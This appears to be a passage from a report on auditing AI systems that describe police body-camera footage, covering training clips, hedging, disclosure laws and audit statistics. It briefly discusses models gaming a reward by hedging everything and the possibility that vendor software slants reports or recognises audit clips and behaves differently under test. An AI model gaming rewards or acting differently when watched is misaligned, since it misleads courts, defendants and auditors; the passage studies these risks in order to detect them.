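The correction requires two labels for each claim, and for some claims nobody can supply the second. Police records may establish whether the man had a gun, but usually nothing establishes what he intended, and squared error can't be calculated without a known answer. For claims about intent, a developer could instead follow OpenAI's approach to ungrounded inferences and reward the model for stating that the recording doesn't show what the man intended.

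### Clips to train on

Suitable training data would include clips that differ in only one disputed detail. Actors could perform the same turn, hand movement and fall three times, once holding a gun, once holding a phone and once holding nothing. A model that has learned only how often dark objects turn out to be guns would give the same answer each time and lose points. Yang and colleagues used a written version of this method, changing one number, position, colour or object in a description and leaving the rest alone.

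The training data also needs pairs of videos that differ only in sound. If only one version contains a shout of "gun!", the model should describe the picture the same way in both. Its estimate of the chance of a gun may change, because the shout is evidence. Training on both versions would teach the model to let the shout affect what it infers but not what it reports seeing.

Researchers know what the man in a staged clip was holding, but staged clips tend to be clearer than real footage, a difference Russakovsky blamed for models' poor performance on police video. The actors should therefore work at night and wear real body cameras, and developers should add genuine recordings whose facts investigators later established.

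Labels should come from annotators who disagree about the police, and from both sides of other disputes in the data. Annotators need the option to say that a clip doesn't settle a claim, as in the viewer study proposed earlier. The developer should keep each group's answers separate, because a majority vote would hide a smaller group's disagreement. When groups split over a word such as "lunge", the training target should be a plainer description of the movement, with the exact time.

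For some training clips, the right answer should be "this can't be seen". Damani and colleagues did the equivalent with text by removing the paragraphs a question depended on. For video, a developer could darken the picture, crop out the shooter or drop the frames in which the hand is visible. Each clip needs a matching version in which the detail is clear, or the model may learn to answer "can't be seen" for every night scene. The label should also depend on the frames the model receives, because sampling may have removed the only clear view of the hand.

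### Learning the form without the substance

A model trained to express uncertainty can learn to hedge everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* treats this as a way of gaming the reward. Its judge marks a hedge as an error if the image is clear, and captions with too many phrases such as "possibly" or "might be" receive a further penalty. This penalty limits blanket hedging, but because it counts phrases without checking whether each doubt is justified, it could train away hedges the reader needs on dark, blurred footage. Comparing hedges on matched clear and unclear clips would be safer than counting them.

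Training can make a model express more doubt without improving its judgment. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained to reason at length with ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often in their working. Across several attempts at the same question, they were about as likely to be right when they expressed doubt as when they didn't. Their confidence matched the strength of their reasoning hardly more often than the ordinary models' did.

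Nyandwi and colleagues also report that appropriate confidence was very strongly associated with correct answers. This finding is harder to interpret because the AI judge knew the correct answer when it decided whether the confidence was appropriate. They also measured doubts in the models' reasoning, and those doubts may not appear in the final text.

Another approach expresses doubt in a separate score. *LoVeC* (2025) trains models to rate their confidence in each sentence of a long answer from 0 to 10, and doesn't penalise a false sentence if its rating is low. These ratings may help software find errors, but readers of a narration may remember "he reached for a gun" after they have forgotten the low rating beside it. A narrator's training should therefore penalise some false claims, especially claims about weapons, even when the model rates them low.

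Training on well-written examples can also improve the prose while making perception worse. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, a model first learned to imitate Gemini 3 Pro's detailed captions for a large set of images. Its average score on five tests of visual question answering fell from 66.9 to 58.2. Claim-by-claim reinforcement learning then raised it to at most 63.5. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the original model, the score rose slightly, from 66.9 to 67.5.

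A developer who starts by training a model on thousands of carefully tagged narrations therefore risks teaching it to write tags like "picture, 0:20" fluently while it perceives less of what the clip shows at 0:20 than it did before. The developer can check for this by having the model describe the staged clips before and after training, removing the tags and hedges from both sets of descriptions, and counting how often each set calls the phone a gun.

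## Whether anyone can check afterwards what the AI did

A developer can test a model on staged clips before releasing it, but others may need to check its work once people use it on real recordings. A defence lawyer may want to know who wrote one sentence in a report and whether it matches the footage, which requires the recording and the model's original text. A police chief or regulator may want to know how often the software presents guesses as observations, which requires hundreds of descriptions and people to label them.

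### Who wrote "a threatening gesture"

A description is easy to check against its recording if each claim has a timestamp. Police reports seldom include timestamps, and many of their claims concern things the camera missed. Who wrote a claim matters most when the recording can't confirm or refute it. Suppose a report says that a man "made a threatening gesture", an example from EFF, and the man was off camera at the time. If the officer wrote the sentence, it is his account of what he saw, and a lawyer can question him about it. If software wrote it from the audio alone, perhaps nobody saw a gesture.

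EFF investigated Draft One in July 2025, using Axon's manuals and public records from police agencies, and found that outsiders often cannot tell which parts of a report the AI wrote and which the officer wrote. The officer edits the draft and copies it into the department's records system, and the draft disappears when he closes the window. If he ran the software several times on the same audio, nobody can find out later whether the drafts differed.

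According to EFF, Axon promoted its audit log as the main way to make the product's use transparent. There are two logs, one covering a report and the other an officer's activity. Both record when the officer requested a draft and when he signed the acknowledgement that he had reviewed it, but neither preserves the draft's wording.

Some departments could not count their AI-drafted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025 by searching for a sentence in each report that named Draft One. Axon kept its own record of which reports used Draft One, and exported the data for a Colorado department that was struggling to answer a journalist's request.

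An Axon product manager said the company chose not to store drafts to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. A colleague added that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF replied that a word processor's drafts all come from one author, whereas Axon's software writes the first version and an officer edits it. EFF has the better argument, but Axon's worry has some basis, because a defence lawyer could use a saved draft to embarrass an officer who did his job by deleting a false sentence from it.

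### What California and Utah require

California addressed both concerns in SB 524, which the governor signed into law on 10 October 2025. The California Legislature's *Penal Code section 13663* requires any report written wholly or partly with AI to disclose that and name each program used. The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true. For as long as the department keeps the report, it must also keep the first draft and a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI processed. Under the law, a draft does not count as the officer's statement, which should ease some of the worry about deleted sentences.

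A judge, defence lawyer or auditor can compare the first draft with the final report to see which words came from the software, as EFF explained when the governor signed the law. Draft One, as it worked in July 2025, could not have met the requirement to save the first draft. Police in Fresno were using it when the law passed, according to the local radio station KVPR (2025). To keep using it lawfully, they needed either a change to the product or their own way of saving drafts.

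The law still leaves gaps. An earlier version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025) would have made departments keep every draft and every change. Under the final law, an officer who generates three drafts and uses the third has to keep only the first. Departments don't have to keep the transcript, the vendor's instructions to the model or the model's version number, so an auditor may not be able to tell why a false sentence appeared. The law's definition of AI covers software that drafts reports from camera recordings or an officer's dictation, but it may not cover a general chatbot that an officer types notes into.

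Utah had acted first. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since 7 May 2025, requires a disclaimer on AI-assisted reports and a certificate that the author has reviewed the report for accuracy. It has no provision for keeping drafts, so a reader learns that AI contributed but can't find out what it contributed.

A Utah senator tried to add to this in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required departments to publish which safeguards their software offered, and whether they required each one, left it unused or let staff switch it off. The safeguards included requiring a minimum amount of editing and deliberately inserting obvious errors. A defence lawyer could then have seen whether the department tried to catch officers who signed without reading. The state senate passed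 the bill 28–0, but it died in the other chamber on 6 March, according to FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

### Disclaimers that a court could not use

The Arizona drink-driving case shows how little a disclaimer can achieve without a saved draft. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that the trooper's note described all the facts as "based solely on the officer's account". The court had what it needed if that was true, but Daniel Fenzel, the court commissioner who heard the case, had no way to test it.

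Fenzel faced the same problem later in November, when police in Gilbert, Arizona, used Draft One for a report about a woman accused of holding a knife in front of a relative's face. According to the Phoenix Focal, he found no probable cause for the most serious charge, mainly because the report did not establish that the relative had reason to fear imminent injury. He let the lesser charges stand but gave the evidence limited weight because he knew little about how much the AI had contributed.

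County prosecutors had by then sent police a model disclaimer, while admitting that they didn't know what judges wanted. In it, the officer states that he used AI "solely as an administrative writing aid" for things like grammar and organisation, and that all the facts came from his own investigation. That could be true if he wrote his own account and asked software to tidy it, but it would usually be false with Draft One, which writes the narrative from the audio before the officer types anything. An officer who pasted the disclaimer under such a report would be adding an inaccurate statement to a document he swears is true.

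### A federal rule that did not advance

In August 2025, federal rulemakers published for public comment a proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which would require more than a disclaimer. It would apply when a party offered a machine's output without an expert witness and a human giving the same evidence would have to meet Rule 702's standard for experts. The party would have to show that the output would help the jury, rested on sufficient facts or data, came from reliable methods, and reflected a reliable application of those methods to the case. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt.

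The Justice Department's representative on the drafting committee voted against publishing the proposal. Critics argued that judges could already exclude unreliable machine output under Rule 702, and that the exemption for simple instruments was vague. Some also feared that a rule for machine evidence offered without an expert would encourage lawyers to leave the expert out, and the other side would then have nobody to question. In June 2026 the rulemakers decided not to advance the proposal, so judges continued to apply the existing rules.

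Rule 707 might have done little about narration anyway. New Jersey's courts treat a person who narrates a video as a lay witness. A federal judge who took the same view could decide that a machine's plain description of movements did not have to meet the expert standard. The federal rules of evidence also don't apply to most bail and preliminary hearings. The advance written summary that New Jersey requires from each side may be more useful to defendants who go to trial, because it gives the defence time to compare the narration with the footage.

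A judge who did apply a reliability standard would want to know how often the software is wrong about recordings like the one in the case, and checking a single description can't show that.

### When the vendor also makes the Taser

Checking reports one at a time would also miss a slight but consistent slant, such as one in favour of the vendor's other products. Stanley's best evidence that vendors have a motive to introduce one is a training slideshow in which Vigilant Solutions, a maker of licence-plate readers, recommended that police leave the readers out of their reports if they could. Motorola Solutions bought Vigilant in 2019 and now sells an AI report-writing product alongside plate readers, body cameras and face recognition. A company that controls the model could instruct it to leave out mentions of the company's products, without having to persuade officers to do so.

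Stanley doubts that any company does this yet, but he argues that companies have the motive and the opportunity. He compares the situation to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and ran more cleanly until it was over. Auditors should therefore submit their clips through ordinary accounts, in the usual format, so that the software cannot easily recognise a test.

Auditors could test for a slant by collecting recordings in which an officer audibly announces that he is using a Taser, and others in which he announces pepper spray. If the drafts mention the spray 95% of the time and the Taser 80% of the time, someone should ask the vendor why. The cause might be innocent, such as a speech-recognition program that often mishears "Taser", so the auditors would also need the transcripts.

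### How to audit many descriptions

The same approach can measure how well a system separates observation from inference. An audit could have five steps:

1. Choose the recordings. The auditors draw them at random from those the system actually describes, with extra recordings made at night, in noise or during a use of force. They add staged clips whose facts they know.
2. Generate the descriptions. They use the ordinary product with its ordinary settings, note the version, and run every clip twice.
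3. Split each description into claims, with one assertion in each. They remove hedges, source tags and confidence levels and store them separately, so "he was probably reaching for a gun (inference)" becomes "he was reaching for a gun".
4. Label the claims. Annotators watch the recording and write down what they see and hear before reading any claims. They then label each claim as visible, inferable or unsupported.
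5. Restore the hedges and tags. Someone who hasn't seen the labels records whether the description presented each claim as an observation or as an inference.

A visible claim is an observation of something seen or heard in the recording, and an annotator who chooses this label must give the moment that confirms it. An inferable claim is an inference with some basis in the recording. An unsupported claim has no basis in the recording, or the recording contradicts it.

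The annotators should not know which system made a claim or how confident it was, because a tag such as "picture, 0:20" could lead them to think they saw something. The auditors should mix in some false claims to find out whether annotators are agreeing too readily. At least three people should label each claim, including some who trust the police and some who don't.

### An example with 200 claims

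Suppose the auditors choose 20 clips and each description contains ten claims. These invented results show how often the AI presented each kind of claim correctly.

| Annotators' label | Presented as an observation | Presented as an inference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 132 | 8 | 140 |
| Inferable | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Unsupported | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 161 | 39 | 200 |

The system presented 14 of its 40 inferences (35%) as observations, which is the most direct measure of whether it separates the two. A reader may care more about all 161 claims presented as observations, shown in the first column. Of these, 29 were not visible, so someone who believed them all would be wrong 18% of the time.

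The 14 are marking errors, which better training on wording could reduce. Some of the 15 are probably perception errors, which it would not.

A developer could improve the 35% by making the model hedge everything, so the auditors should also report how many visible claims the model hedged (8 of 140, or 6%).

With only 40 inferences, the 95% confidence interval around the 35% runs from about 22% to 50%. It should be wider still, because claims from the same clip tend to be wrong together. Auditors can identify a bad system with a sample this small, but they can't rank two similar ones. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, they would need about 350 inferences (1.96² × 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 0.05²). If inferences are as frequent as in this sample, that means checking 1,750 claims from 175 clips.

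The figures also depend on the annotators. Suppose two of them give the same label to 170 of the 200 claims, or 85%. If each labels 70% of claims visible, 20% inferable and 10% unsupported, they would agree 54% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.85 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If most disagreements are about whether a claim is visible or inferable, the 35% partly reflects who did the labelling, and the auditors should publish that figure separately for each group.

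To check the model's calibration, auditors need to know which of its inferences were true. Staged clips and police records might establish this for 20 of the 39 claims presented as inferences. Say the model gave ten of these 85% confidence and seven were true, and gave the other ten 60% confidence and six were true. The model looks overconfident at the higher level, but a perfectly calibrated model would get seven or fewer right out of ten about 18% of the time. The auditors should wait for more data before criticising it. They should exclude claims about intent unless evidence outside the recording shows whether they were true.

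Omissions don't appear in the table, because annotators label only what the model wrote. Before anyone reads the descriptions, people on each side of the dispute should list the details that matter in each clip. Suppose they list 50 details that help the officer and 50 that help the person he stopped, and the model omits 5 of the officer's and 13 of the other person's. The overall omission rate of 18% would not show that the model omitted more than twice as many details from one side as from the other.

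### Changing only the race, the uniform or the question

Some faults appear only when auditors compare descriptions of the same recording or nearly identical ones. The simplest test keeps the recording the same and changes the question. The auditors ask "What happens in this video?" and then, in a new session, "Why did the officer shoot him?" Because a model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, they also run the neutral question a second time and compare its two answers. If 10 of 200 claims change between the two neutral runs and 26 change with the loaded question, the wording probably accounts for about 16 of the 26.

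Actors can perform the same scene twice, once with the officer in uniform and once in ordinary clothes, to test how the uniform affects the model's description. Some differences are correct, since the model has less reason to write "an officer" in the second version. But if it writes "restrains" for the first version and "attacks" for the second, even though the movement is the same, it is using the clothes to interpret the movement.

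An AI should describe a movement or an object the same way whatever the person's race. Auditors could test this by filming actors of different races performing the same actions, although no two people move identically. They could also use editing software to change a person's apparent race in one recording, which preserves the movement but may affect the contrast in dark footage. Using both methods and many pairs of actors would be sensible.

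Suppose a test uses 100 matched pairs of clips in which nobody has a gun. In 12 pairs, the model reports a gun only when the man is black, and in 3 only when he is white. In the other 85, it reports a gun in both versions or in neither. If race made no difference, each of the 15 mismatches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. That would justify a larger test before a department relied on the software.

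### Who could run the audit

The vendor has the best access, including the model, its instructions and the logs, but it has an interest in the result. A police department has the recordings and, in California, the first drafts, but few departments have the staff to do an audit. The Federation of American Scientists notes that about three-quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers, and that most lack the expertise to judge whether AI reports are reliable. A state agency or a university could run one audit for many departments. If three people each spent two minutes on every claim, labelling the 200 claims would take about 20 hours of work, and the larger audit about 175.

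An outside auditor would need the original recordings, the unedited drafts with any tags and confidence levels, and permission to run the same version of the product on new clips. To find out where an error began, the auditor would also need the transcripts and a record of which frames the model received. Privacy is an obstacle because body cameras record victims, children and the insides of people's homes. California bars vendors from sharing a department's data except for the department's own purposes or under a court order. An audit that the department commissions would probably qualify, but one by a critic of the department probably wouldn't.

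An auditor who has the drafts could also measure how many errors officers catch in review. Suppose the recordings contradict 12 of the 20 unsupported claims in the example, and 8 of those 12 are still in the signed reports. The officers caught a third of the errors. The auditor should leave out the eight unsupported claims that the recordings don't contradict, because an officer may have seen something the camera missed.

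General chatbots are easier to test in one respect, because anyone with an account can upload staged clips and label the answers. But outsiders can't get a fair sample of the recordings people upload and the questions they ask about them. Only the company has those, and users may have good reasons not to want them shared.
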